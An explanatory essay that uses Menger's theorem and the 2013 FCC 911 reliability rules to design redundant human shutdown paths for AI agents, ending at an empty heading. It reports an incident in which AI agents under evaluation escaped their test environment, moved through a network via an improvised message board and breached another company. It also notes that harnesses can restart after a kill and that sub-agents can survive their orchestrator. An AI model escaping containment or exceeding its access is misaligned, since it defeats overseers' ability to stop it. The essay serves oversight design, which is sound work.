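# Two-connected shutdown paths: Menger's theorem as a design rule for redundant human oversight of AI systems

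## What is a shutdown path, and when does it have a single point of failure?

A shutdown path is the chain of people, software, links and equipment through which a decision to stop an AI system takes effect. Public discussion mostly uses the term "kill switch", which comes from industry. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) define it as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event, and note that such systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, says a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

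A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone disables the whole path. According to the online essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, software engineers consider finding one a devastating criticism of a design. The obvious remedy is to build a second path, but two paths that look separate may share a component that is easy to miss, and then the second adds much less protection than it seems to.

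### The model and the program that runs it

The systems that people most worry about stopping are agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and the email is sent only if another program, which has access to the email account, executes that request.

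Stopping the system therefore means stopping the program or something it depends on, such as the server, the network connection or the power supply. The program is conventional software, as Perez points out, and conventional measures will halt it whatever the model produces. Someone can revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account), close the account or cut the connection. Telling the model to stop is weaker, because it only changes the text the model reads. The model may well end the task, but nothing forces it to.

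"The program" is a simplification, because in practice several programs share the work. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides that work in a service that runs agents for customers. A harness calls the model in a loop and routes its requests to the right tools. A sandbox is a closed environment where the model can run code and edit files. A log records everything that happens in the session, and some of the credentials are kept in a separate vault that neither the sandbox nor the harness can read.

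Anthropic designed this arrangement to survive breakdowns. If a sandbox dies, the harness passes the failure back to Claude as an error, and Claude can retry in a new one. If the harness crashes, a fresh harness reads the log and resumes from the last event. This serves customers with long tasks well, but it complicates stopping the system. Unless the service can distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash, a person who kills the harness may only trigger a restart. If someone instead revoked the credentials in the vault, the agent could still run code in its sandbox but could no longer use the outside services those credentials open. How much of the system halts therefore depends partly on the stop point, the place where someone acts to halt it.

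### The stages of a stop

The stop point comes late in the path. Before that, somebody has to notice a problem, decide that it warrants a stop, have the authority to order one, and send the command. Then the command has to take effect, and somebody has to confirm that it did. Each of these stages can fail on its own.

People can notice a problem with an AI system and still decide not to stop it, as happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call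 staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A second person with the power to decide might have changed the outcome, but a second alarm probably would not have changed much, because the first had already reached people.

Much simpler machines have the same weakness. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked, working stop button that anyone present was allowed to press, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

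Authorising a stop is a separate step, because the person who sees the danger may have no power to order one. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to give the operator in charge of the unit authority to order one. In a similar example for AI, Perez describes an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the cases of informational and economic harm mostly had some practical means of stopping, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it. Cases involving physical harms or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. Coding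 of this kind is rough, but the split suggests that adding a spare switch and adding a spare person with authority address different problems.

Somebody has to know where to send the command, so an out-of-date phone number is enough to break a path at this stage. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a given stop mechanism its "intervention owner". This could be a cloud provider or a data centre operator rather than the company that built the AI system. They list what people need to find out to carry out an order to stop: where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result.

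A shutdown command can arrive and still not be carried out fully. When an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, stops, its sub-agents may stay active. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator passes the stop signal to its sub-agents, along with time limits after which an orphaned agent shuts itself down. A utility could also cut a data centre's power as ordered without stopping the machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site backup supplies kept machines running. People need a report from the site to find this out, so a complete shutdown path includes a channel that carries information to them as well as one that carries their commands back.

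OpenAI's procedure since the breach joins most of these stages. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI monitors read the written reasoning and actions of other models. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This changes the deciding stage, because a doubtful case now leads to a pause. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but that improves only the noticing stage, and noticing had not been enough in June.

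On its own, this procedure is a chain of a monitor, a paging service, a responder and a tool for halting the work, and it breaks if any one of them is missing. OpenAI is addressing at least one of these points of failure, the responder, by building a mechanism to terminate evaluations when the people it pages do not respond. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives the company's longer-term goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

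### Two stop buttons behind one sign-in service

Suppose a company gives its operators two stop buttons. The first revokes an agent's credentials, and the second disconnects its servers from the network. Different teams wrote the software, the buttons run on different machines, and either one is enough to halt the agent. But operators must log in through the same company sign-in service to use either button. If that service goes down, neither button works, even though the company would have told an auditor that it had a backup.

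The language of graphs makes the problem easier to see. A graph in this sense is a drawing of a network. It consists of nodes, which are the components, and links, which are the connections between them. A node can be a person as easily as a machine. A path is a route from one node to another along the links. In the example there are two paths from the operator to the agent:

- operator, sign-in service, first button, agent
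- operator, sign-in service, second button, agent

The paths differ, but they are not disjoint, because both pass through the sign-in service. A cut is a set of nodes or links whose loss leaves no path. The two buttons together form a cut. The sign-in service forms a cut by itself, and engineers call a cut with one member a single point of failure.

Some invented numbers show what this costs. Let each button and the sign-in service be out of order 1% of the time, with no connection between their faults. If the two buttons needed no login, both would be out together only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 occasions. With the shared login, a stop fails whenever the service is down, and also on the rare occasions when the service is up and both buttons are out:

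0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

That is about once in a hundred, roughly a hundred times worse than the pair of buttons would suggest. The second button does help a little, since one button behind the same login would fail about 2% of the time. But a third or a tenth button would achieve almost nothing, because the failure rate can never fall below the 1% that comes from the sign-in service. What would help is a route around it, for instance a phone call to a technician at the data centre who can pull out the network cable. (This assumes that the technician's number is not stored somewhere that needs a login.)

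Multiplying the two probabilities in the first case shows how often both failures happen only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. A power cut that disables both buttons would break this assumption, as would a programming error that both teams made. Disjoint paths on a drawing do not guarantee independent failures, because the drawing shows only which components are connected, and two unconnected components can still fail for the same reason.

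### The rule and its origin

The design rule under examination is that after the loss of any one component, some authorised person can still stop the system.

"Any one" means that the designer removes each component in turn and checks what remains. A path fails the test if losing any single component breaks it, however unlikely that loss is. This check requires no probabilities. They matter later, for estimating how much safety the rule adds, which depends on how often two components fail at the same time. Components include people, accounts and connections as well as machines, so a company in which only one employee may order a stop breaks the rule regardless of its equipment. The agent itself does not count as a component because it is the endpoint of the path.

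Stopping the system has to mean stopping all of it, which is a demanding condition when agents are spread over several companies' equipment. Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop it entirely. If a full halt takes two separate actions, the rule is not satisfied when either action has only one route to it. A person with a working button can't use it to prevent harm if they never learn of the danger, so the channels that carry warnings need the same check as the ones that carry commands.

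"Loss" means that a component stops working or stops sending messages. The rule as stated does not cover the harder case of a component that keeps working but sends false messages.

The rule comes from network engineering, where telephone engineers join important points by two separate routes so that no single failure cuts service. The mathematics behind this practice is Menger's theorem, which relates the number of separate routes between two points to the number of components that must fail to disconnect them. No published work appears to state the rule in those terms for stopping AI systems, though the informal idea is common. OpenAI concludes from the breach that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", and Perez proposes that the law require a working means of interruption at every point where someone could halt an agent, with redundant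 channels in case a stop fails. Neither gives a method for deciding whether two channels are actually separate.

The closest formal relative is probably peer oversight, which Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define on a graph of decisions in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. In one of their examples, six factories take turns discharging a pollutant into one of the lakes beside them, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. Three AI agents control two factories each. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever fish die under this arrangement, at least two of the agents could each have prevented it at some point, whatever the others did. They call this two-oversight and describe it as a defence against a single rogue agent. More generally, k-oversight requires at least k such agents for every harmful outcome, and they show that wherever it is achievable, k agents are enough to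 achieve it.

Like the shutdown rule, this definition requires a second party able to prevent the harm. However, the nodes in Mohsen and Naumov's graph are decisions rather than equipment, and the definition assumes that an agent who chooses an action can carry it out. Two agents would still count as two even if both their commands ran through one sign-in service.

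## What does Menger's theorem guarantee, and how is it checked?

Menger's theorem, published by the topologist Karl Menger in 1927, is a result in graph theory, the branch of mathematics that studies networks. For any two points in a network, it equates the largest number of separate paths between them with the smallest number of components whose loss leaves no path. For the design rule, this means that if a system lacks two separate shutdown routes, the failure of some single component will cut every route.

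"Separate" can mean sharing no link or sharing no node, and the difference matters a good deal. A network of seven nodes is enough to show it. It extends the earlier case of two stop buttons behind one sign-in service by giving the operator two laptops. The operator is s, the laptops are a and b, the sign-in service is c, the buttons are d and e, and the agent is t. Either button halts the agent. Commands travel along eight links:

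- s→a and s→b, from the operator to the laptops
- a→c and b→c, from the laptops to the sign-in service
- c→d and c→e, from the sign-in service to the buttons
- d→t and e→t, from the buttons to the agent

### Links, nodes and directions

In the link version of the theorem, for any two distinct nodes s and t, the maximum number of link-disjoint paths from s to t equals the minimum number of links whose removal leaves no path from s to t. In the example, both numbers are two. The paths s→a→c→d→t and s→b→c→e→t share no link, and removing s→a and s→b cuts the operator off.

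So the network survives the loss of any one connection, but not the loss of the sign-in service, c, because both paths run through it. The node version of the theorem covers this case. For two nodes s and t with no direct link between them, the maximum number of paths that share no node except s and t equals the minimum number of other nodes whose removal leaves no path from s to t. In the example, both numbers are one.

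Two paths that share a link also share the nodes at its ends, so the node version is the stricter test. Shutdown paths consist largely of people, accounts and services, which are nodes, and when a node fails, all its links fail too. A designer who counted only link-disjoint paths would approve a design whose paths share the sign-in service.

The node version excludes direct links because removing other nodes cannot separate s from t if a link joins them. A designer can avoid this restriction by drawing the link as a node, so that a cable from s to t becomes s→cable→t. This is worth doing for every cable that might fail, because a single check of the nodes then covers the cables too.

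Suppose the company sets up an emergency account on laptop b that opens the second button without the sign-in service. This adds the link b→e. The paths s→a→c→d→t and s→b→e→t share no nodes except s and t, so the node version now gives two, and no single node's failure would block every command. The five nodes between the operator and the agent form ten pairs, and four of those pairs would still block every command if both nodes failed: a and b, b and c, c and e, or d and e.

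The theorem also holds for directed graphs, in which links are one-way and paths must follow the arrows. Tibor Gallai pointed this out in a footnote in 1938, according to *On the history of combinatorial optimization*. Shutdown paths need this directed version. Suppose the new link had run from e to b, carrying status reports from the button back to the laptop. No command could travel from b to e, so the sign-in service would still be a single point of failure, but a drawing without arrows would show the same two separate routes as before.

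### Why the two numbers are equal

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose k paths from s to t share no node in between. Each failed node lies on at most one of them, so k−1 failures can break at most k−1 paths, leaving at least one intact. Every cut must therefore contain at least k nodes. The same argument works for links. In the example with b→e, a cut must include at least one of a, c and d, and at least one of b and e, as all four pairs above do.

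This half is useful on its own, because anyone who can identify two disjoint paths has shown that no single failure blocks a stop. The other half, which makes the test complete, is that k disjoint paths exist if every cut needs at least k nodes. This is much less obvious. When c fails, a route through b and e survives, and when b fails, a route through a survives, but nothing so far shows that two of the surviving routes must be disjoint.

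Specialists also found the theorem hard to believe. When Menger described it to the graph theorist Dénes Kőnig in Budapest in 1930, Kőnig left determined to find a counterexample that evening. The next day he greeted Menger with "A sleepless night!" Menger's original proof did have a gap. As Aharoni and Berger note in *Menger's theorem for infinite graphs*, he had assumed without proof that the theorem holds for bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups. Kőnig proved that case in 1931.

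A convenient modern proof of Menger's theorem uses flows. In the 1950s T. E. Harris and a retired general, Frank Ross, modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for the US Air Force. In a report that the Pentagon declassified in 1999, they looked for a minimum cut, the least rail capacity that bombers would have to destroy to stop the traffic. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, at the RAND Corporation, proved that the maximum traffic between two points equals the capacity of the smallest cut between them. Elias, Feinstein and Shannon, who also proved the result, wrote that communication theorists seemed to have accepted it without proof for some time. *Paths and Flows*, by Schrijver, quotes their warning that it is "by no means obvious" that traffic can reach this limit.

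Menger's theorem follows if every link has a capacity of one. A flow then amounts to a set of used links in which every node other than s and t has as many used links coming in as going out. The value of the flow is the number of used links leaving s, minus the number entering it.

The algorithm starts with no link in use and searches for a route from s to t that goes forward along unused links or backward along used ones. If the search reaches t, the algorithm marks the links it followed forward as used and those it followed backward as unused, which raises the value of the flow by one. It then searches again. A search must eventually fail, because the value cannot exceed the number of links leaving s.

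When a search fails, let U be the set of nodes it reached. Every link leading out of U must be in use, or the search would have followed it. No link leading into U can be in use, or the search would have followed it backward. The flow therefore leaves U along every outgoing link and never returns, so the number of outgoing links equals the value of the flow, k.

Removing the k exits leaves no path from s to t, so they form a cut of k links. The used links also contain k link-disjoint paths, which we can find one at a time by following used links from s to t, dropping any loops, and setting each path aside before starting the next. By the easy half of the theorem, no cut can be smaller than k and no collection of link-disjoint paths can be larger. The size of the smallest cut and the maximum number of link-disjoint paths are therefore both k, which proves the link version.

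The node version splits each node v other than s and t into two nodes, v-in and v-out, with a single link from v-in to v-out. Links that arrived at v now arrive at v-in, and links that left v now leave from v-out. Since the inner link has a capacity of one, only one path can pass through v, so link-disjoint paths in the split network are node-disjoint paths in the original. An inner link in a cut stands for its node. An ordinary link in a cut can be replaced by an end node that is neither s nor t, which must exist because no link joins s to t directly. Kuipers (2012), in *An Overview of Algorithms for Network Survivability*, credits this method to George Dantzig and Fulkerson.

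### Running the check

The proof also gives a procedure for finding node-disjoint paths, and it corrects a mistake that is easy to make by hand. Suppose the route in daily use is s→b→c→e→t, the emergency link b→e is in place, and the network contains two node-disjoint paths. A designer who wants a backup will probably start from the daily route, cross out b, c and e, and look for another route. Only a and d are left, and a leads only to c, so the designer finds no backup and may wrongly conclude that the company needs new equipment.

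Engineers call this way of searching "active path first". Starting from s→b→e→t, the path with the fewest links, would have worked here, but only by luck. If the emergency account takes a long time to unlock, a search for the quickest route will still start with the path through c. Kuipers contrasts active path first with Suurballe's algorithm, which uses augmenting searches like the one in the proof and always finds two disjoint paths if they exist.

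The flow method starts from the same unhelpful path and repairs it. In the split network, b, c and e are in use, and the second search goes as follows:

1. It moves forward from s through laptop a to c-in.
2. It cannot go forward through c, whose inner link is in use. It goes backward along b→c to b-out, which cancels that link.
3. It moves forward along the emergency link from b-out to e-in.
4. The inner link of e is also in use, so it goes backward along c→e to c-out and cancels that link as well.
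5. It moves forward from c-out through d to t.

With b→c and c→e cancelled, the links still in use form two paths, s→a→c→d→t and s→b→e→t. Each contains part of the original path.

Without the emergency link, the second search reaches c-in and goes backward to b-out as before. From there it can only go back through b to s, where it stops. It has reached both halves of a and b but only the incoming half of c, and the only link out of that set is c's inner link. A failed check therefore identifies a component whose failure would block every route, in this case c.

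The rule requires only two disjoint paths, so two searches are enough to check it, and neither needs to examine any link more than a few times. Deleting each component in turn, as in the rule itself, is even simpler. TU Ilmenau's lecture slides *Network Resilience* describe this method for whole networks. Deletion takes longer but finds all single points of failure, whereas a failed flow search may reveal only one.

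Either method takes a computer a fraction of a second on a drawing with a few hundred components. Researchers are still developing faster algorithms for the general maximum-flow problem, but checking a shutdown path doesn't require them. *Approximating Directed Connectivity in Almost-Linear Time* (2025) cites a 2022 algorithm by Li Chen and colleagues whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the network. *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (2025) gives an algorithm for networks with node capacities whose running time includes the logarithm of the number of nodes, raised to the 46th power.

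### The people and the stop points

The analysis so far assumes that the operator cannot fail. The node version counts only the nodes between s and t, so it gives two for the example with the emergency link, even though the whole arrangement depends on one person being awake. The design rule counts people as components, so the two-point version is the wrong one for it.

The version that Menger (1927) published in *Zur allgemeinen Kurventheorie* ("On the General Theory of Curves") concerns two finite sets of points on a curve. For a graph with two sets of nodes P and Q, it equates the maximum number of paths from P to Q that share no nodes, including endpoints, with the minimum number of nodes whose removal leaves no path from P to Q. The nodes that may fail include members of P and Q.

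For a shutdown path, P should contain everyone who has the authority and the means to order a stop, and Q should contain every stop point that is sufficient to halt the system. In the example, P contains only the operator, s, and Q contains the buttons d and e. The answer is one, because every path starts with s. If the company authorises a second person, r, who can use laptop a, the answer rises to two, because the paths r→a→c→d and s→b→e have nothing in common. Somebody can then still stop the agent if any one of the two people, two laptops, two buttons and the sign-in service fails.

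Textbooks also contain a similar version for sets that is unsuitable here, and *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives both. In the unsuitable version, the removed nodes must lie outside P and Q, and paths may share their ends. It would count two paths in the lone operator case, hiding the dependence on that one operator.

A node can also belong to both P and Q. If a designer draws an authorised technician and the power switch beside them as one node, that node is a complete path with no links. Aharoni and Berger point out that a set separating P from Q must include every such node. This is reasonable, since no failure elsewhere would stop the technician from using the switch.

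The check on sets adds an artificial start with a link to each person in P and an artificial end with a link from each stop point in Q. It then splits all the real nodes, including the people and the stop points, and searches as before. In the example, the agent t already serves as the artificial end, so the two-point version handled the buttons correctly and was wrong only at the human end. It would also be wrong at the other end if a designer chose a single circuit breaker as t.

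A stop point belongs in Q only if it can halt everything by itself. A full halt may take two separate actions, for example when an agent runs on two companies' equipment. The designer should then check each action separately, with its own people and stop points, and each check should find at least two disjoint paths.

### Why the rule does not need a two-connected network

Telephone networks have to let any subscriber reach any other, so their engineers care about every pair of points. Hassler Whitney presented the relevant result in 1931 and published it in 1932. A network is k-connected if it has more than k nodes and stays connected after the loss of any k−1 of them. Whitney proved that this holds exactly when every two nodes have at least k paths between them that share no other node. According to TU Ilmenau, a network must therefore be (r+1)-connected for any two remaining nodes to be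 able to communicate after any r nodes fail.

A shutdown path does not require the whole network to be two-connected. In the example, the second authorised person, r, can reach the system only through laptop a. If that laptop fails, r is cut off, so the network is not two-connected. But s can still use laptop b and the second button, which is all the rule requires. A company that insisted on a two-connected network would have to buy another connection for r and for every printer and log server in the drawing, although none of those devices carries a command to stop.

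The whole-network standard can also be too weak. Without r, and with every link treated as two-way, the seven original nodes lie on a single ring: s, a, c, d, t, e, b and back to s. Removing any one node from a ring leaves the others connected, so the network is two-connected even though it still has only one person who can order a stop.

Checking only the routes that matter also makes repairs easier to plan. Finding the cheapest set of links that makes a whole network two-connected is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. For a single shutdown path, the designer can set the price of existing links to zero, give proposed links their real price, and find the cheapest flow of two units. Kuipers notes that such a flow corresponds to the cheapest pair of disjoint paths, and fast methods for finding one have existed for decades.

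### Probability, delay, capacity and false messages

The theorem counts components without accounting for how often they fail. If each of the five nodes between s and t is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others, s would fail to stop the agent in about 1.02% of attempts without the emergency link and about 0.04% with it. (The share of time a component works is its mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and its mean repair time.) If the sign-in service is instead out only one millionth of the time, the figure is about 0.02% with or without the link, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from losing both laptops or both buttons. In both cases, the theorem's count is one without the link and two with it.

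It also gives only the size of the smallest cut, not the number of cuts of that size. The 0.04% comes from the four dangerous pairs, each with about a 0.01% chance that both members fail together. A design with forty such pairs would also score two, but would be roughly ten times as likely to fail. All these figures assume that failures are independent.

With a time limit, the two numbers in the theorem need not be equal. *How quickly can you pack short paths?* (2024) reports that László Lovász and colleagues showed that the theorem does not directly generalise to paths of limited length. In the example, suppose that s→a and d→t take three minutes each, that every other link, including b→e, takes one minute, and that a stop has to arrive within six minutes. Whichever single node fails, some route still takes six minutes or less. If b fails, for instance, s→a→c→e→t takes exactly six. But the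 only pair of node-disjoint paths includes s→a→c→d→t, which takes eight minutes.

So a shutdown path can satisfy the rule within the deadline without having two disjoint routes that are both fast enough. When time matters, the designer should delete each component in turn and time the fastest remaining route, rather than count disjoint paths. This check is easy for single failures but becomes difficult for larger numbers of failures. *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of links whose removal leaves no path of at most four links.

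The capacity of one in the flow method only keeps the paths disjoint and does not measure how much a route can carry. A phone call to a technician who unplugs servers one at a time counts as a path, and so does a command that revokes ten thousand credentials at once. Kuipers handles a similar problem in communication networks by removing low-capacity links before searching for disjoint paths. The same precaution would work here if the designer left out of the drawing any component that could not handle a full shutdown.

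Disjoint paths can also lie close together, which matters if faults spread. In the example, the sign-in service c is linked to the second button e, so malware that spread from one to the other would break both paths. In *A counterexample to the coarse Menger conjecture*, Nguyen, Scott and Seymour (2024) studied a variant in which the paths must stay at least a set number of links apart. An approximate form of Menger's theorem holds for two such paths, but they showed that it is false for three or more.

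Finally, the theorem, like the rule, assumes that a failed component sends nothing. Suppose instead that laptop a shows that the agent has stopped and laptop b shows that it is still running. The operator has two reports from disjoint paths and cannot tell from the reports alone which one is false. Outvoting f components that send false reports takes 2f+1 disjoint paths, so outvoting one takes three.

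## How do telephone and emergency-call networks use the two-path rule?

The cheapest network connecting a set of telephone exchanges has no spare paths, so following the two-path rule costs extra. If some of the cables form a loop, the company can save money by leaving one out, and every exchange can still reach every other through the rest of the loop. The cheapest network therefore has no loops, and mathematicians call a connected network without loops a tree. A tree that joins n nodes has n−1 links, and losing any one of them splits it in two.

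The two-path rule mattered less when networks used copper cable, because its limited capacity forced companies to spread traffic over many routes. Fortz explains in *Topology-Constrained Network Design* (2020) that optical fibre removed that limit. Digging a trench for a cable is expensive, but new equipment at the ends can raise the cable's capacity fairly cheaply, so companies had good reason to dig few trenches and send more traffic through each. Their networks became sparse, sometimes almost treelike, and a single cut could interrupt far more calls than before.

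Designers responded by looking for the cheapest two-connected network, in which any two nodes are joined by two paths that share no other node. Clyde Monma and David Shallcross published methods for designing such networks in 1989, and Monma continued the work with Martin Grötschel and Mechthild Stoer.

### What the second path costs

In an invented example, a company wants to connect three exchanges, A, B and C, and a distant village, D. The possible cables cost 4 million dollars for A–B, 5 for B–C, 6 for A–C, 6 for C–D, 10 for B–D and 12 for A–D.

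| Design | Cables | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest tree | A–B, B–C, C–D | 15 |
| Two paths between exchanges, one to the village | A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D | 21 |
| Two paths between every pair | A–B, B–D, C–D, A–C | 26 |

Protecting the exchanges requires one more cable and raises the cost by 40%. The village still loses service if C or the C–D cable fails, but the remaining exchanges can always reach each other. Protecting the village as well costs another 5 million, which the company may prefer to spend elsewhere.

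In the standard model, the company makes that choice separately for each node by giving it a requirement of 0, 1 or 2. Each pair of nodes needs as many disjoint paths as the smaller of their two requirements. In the middle design, each exchange has a requirement of 2 and the village has 1, so two exchanges need two paths between them, while an exchange and the village need one. A node with a requirement of 0 is optional, and the company connects it only if that makes the rest of the network cheaper.

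Menger's theorem lets the company state these requirements as conditions on cuts, which are divisions of the nodes into two groups. The company chooses the cheapest set of cables that meets the conditions for every cut. At least one cable must cross between the groups if each contains a node with a requirement of 1 or more, and at least two must cross if each contains a node with a requirement of 2. These conditions ensure two link-disjoint paths between any two nodes with a requirement of 2. To ensure node-disjoint paths, the company also deletes each node in turn and requires at least one cable to cross between the groups whenever both still contain a node with a requirement of 2.

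Fifty nodes can be divided into two groups in more than 500 trillion ways, so nobody writes out all the conditions. A cutting-plane method starts with a few of them, solves an easier version of the problem, and adds only conditions that the answer violates. Raghavan (2004), in *Low-Connectivity Network Design on Series-Parallel Graphs*, credits Grötschel and colleagues with solving some local telephone companies' problems this way. The general problem is NP-hard, but Raghavan gives a fast exact method for networks that designers can build up by repeatedly replacing one link with two in a row or two side by side. Large parts of real telephone networks have this form. (Raghavan also found that one of the shortcuts Grötschel and colleagues had used to split up large problems was incorrect.)

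A shutdown path with one operator is a simple case of this model. The operator and the agent each have a requirement of 2 and everything else has 0, so only the operator and the agent need paths between them. If several people are authorised, giving each of them a requirement of 2 would be stricter than the design rule.

### Why two, and when two are enough

Telephone network designers usually stop at two paths because they assume simultaneous failures are rare enough to ignore. Fortz writes that in fibre networks two failures at once are usually very unlikely, and that operators have found two paths sufficient in most cases.

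The assumption depends on quick repairs as well as reliable cables. Suppose two cables each break once a year, independently, and each repair takes 12 hours. Each cable is then out of order about 0.14% of the time, and both are out together for about one minute a year. Now suppose the second cable is an idle backup, and a break in it goes unnoticed for 30 days. The backup is then out about 8% of the time, and the expected time without service rises to about an hour a year, although the map of the network is the same.

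Shutdown paths are especially prone to this problem because people rarely use them. When a busy telephone cable fails, customers complain and the telephone company soon finds out, but a company might not discover that its second stop button has failed until it tries to use it.

The second path may also be slow. Fortz notes that the cheapest two-connected network is often a single ring, on which traffic may have to go the long way round after a failure. In the middle design above, calls between A and B normally use a cable that costs 4 million, but if it breaks they have to pass through C on cables that cost 11 million and are presumably longer. Designers can limit the number of links on each path or require every link to belong to a short loop, but both remedies tend to cost more.

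Even a short second path helps only if the network detects the failure, moves the traffic and has enough capacity on the remaining route. *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013), an order by the US Federal Communications Commission, describes a fault in lines that carried 911 emergency calls. When many people called at once, a timing mismatch could make the network treat working lines as failed and take them out of service, which reduced capacity when callers most needed it. An industry group had published ways to prevent this in 2011, but two companies that followed only some or none of the advice had trouble with these lines during a storm in 2012.

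Switching also failed in that storm. Telephone companies gave some emergency call centres poor information, so some switched to alternative routes that did not work and others stayed on an alternative after the original was back.

Modern networks automate much of this. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) describes devices that send each other regular "heartbeat" signals. An unanswered signal triggers an alarm and a switch to the backup. The document also cites an industry practice of loading each of two nodes to less than half its capacity, so that either can take over all the traffic. The equivalent for a shutdown path would be to test the backup regularly.

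### The 2012 storm

The American 911 rules are probably the closest legal precedent for a two-path rule on stopping AI systems, because they apply it to a service that people need rarely but urgently. The rules were a response to outages caused by a derecho, a fast-moving windstorm, that crossed the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic states on June 29, 2012. At least 77 emergency call centres, serving more than 3.6 million people, lost some connectivity, and at least 17 lost service completely. In Fairfax County, Virginia, 1.1 million residents had no 911 service for seven hours, and nearly 1,900 calls never reached the county's call centre.

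FCC staff concluded that much of the disruption came from avoidable planning failures rather than physical destruction, although a storm that damages many places at once does challenge the assumption that simultaneous failures are rare. Circuits needed for 911 calls shared components, and backup power did not work. The staff also found that Verizon, which served Fairfax County, did not fully know the routes of its critical circuits until well after they had failed.

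Telephone companies already had voluntary guidelines for keeping 911 circuits separate, and the FCC had publicly reminded them of these in 2010 and again less than a month before the storm. In 2011, companies had assured the FCC that their networks had enough redundancy. The FCC concluded that a purely voluntary approach had not worked, and in December 2013 it adopted binding rules over the dissent of two commissioners.

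### The 2013 order and its audits

The rules required companies that provide 911 service to take reasonable measures to keep it reliable, and to certify each year what they had done about circuits, backup power and monitoring. The standard for circuits was to eliminate all single points of failure, both between the router that directs 911 calls and the telephone exchange serving each call centre, and in the circuits that carry callers' locations.

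The order defines two circuits as physically diverse if they follow separate physical routes and share no point where one failure would disable both. Circuits that share a fibre-optic cable or a circuit board do not qualify, even if their data travels separately. For example, equipment can use two wavelengths in one fibre as separate paths, but a digger can cut both at once. This is the node version of Menger's theorem, with the cables and circuit boards drawn as nodes.

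A company also had to audit its circuits for physical diversity every year. Auditors could trace the routes in the company's records, without digging up cables. AT&T already had software that combined its records of data circuits and physical equipment. Companies without such tools objected to the work. CenturyLink said that auditing and labelling all its circuits would take seven employees two years. Several companies wanted audits less often than yearly.

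The FCC insisted on yearly audits because companies routinely rearrange their circuits, and an engineer who moves one may not realise that it now shares a cable with its backup. The rules therefore also required "tagging", or labelling 911 circuits in the company's database so that engineers know to keep them apart. Shutdown paths could lose their separation in the same way, for instance if an IT department made two independent stop buttons depend on the same new sign-in service.

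The rules for backup power addressed a different mistake. Some exchanges had two generators connected so that if one failed, the building would have no backup power. The second generator made these exchanges less reliable, because both had to work. The order called for each generator to operate independently of the others.

A company that could not meet one of these standards could describe alternative measures and explain why they were sufficient, or argue that the standard did not apply to its network. The FCC accepted that physical diversity always improves reliability but thought requiring it everywhere would cost too much. In parts of rural Alaska, a community may have only one route to the outside world. Where a second cable route was impossible, a company might spread its circuits over different equipment in the same building, or use a satellite or microwave link.

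### Two routes for monitoring

The part of the 2013 order most relevant to AI oversight concerns how companies monitor their own networks. Equipment in the field sends status data to a collection point, often in a telephone exchange, which forwards it to an operations centre where staff look for faults. In the storm, the two main 911 companies each lost this monitoring in the affected area because of a single point of failure. One exchange, for example, had collected the data for dozens of sites in northern Virginia. Without the data, staff could not diagnose faults, which slowed the repairs.

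The FCC responded by applying the two-path rule to monitoring. Companies had to certify whether each service area had physically separate collection points, connected by physically diverse links to at least one operations centre. They also had to audit the collection points and links every year. The expected cost was small, about $732,000 for the whole industry. AT&T and Verizon said they already met the standard or were working towards it.

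This is a legal requirement for redundant oversight channels in the sense used here, since the links carry information to people rather than customers' calls. A regulator can therefore require two ways to monitor a system as well as two ways to use it. But the phrase "at least one" operations centre allows a company to have only one, and a fire there could stop the company from monitoring its network even if every link to the centre was duplicated. The two-point version of Menger's theorem has the same gap. The 2026 rules for older equipment close it, at least on paper, by including operations centres among the facilities that should be physically diverse.

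### The 2026 order

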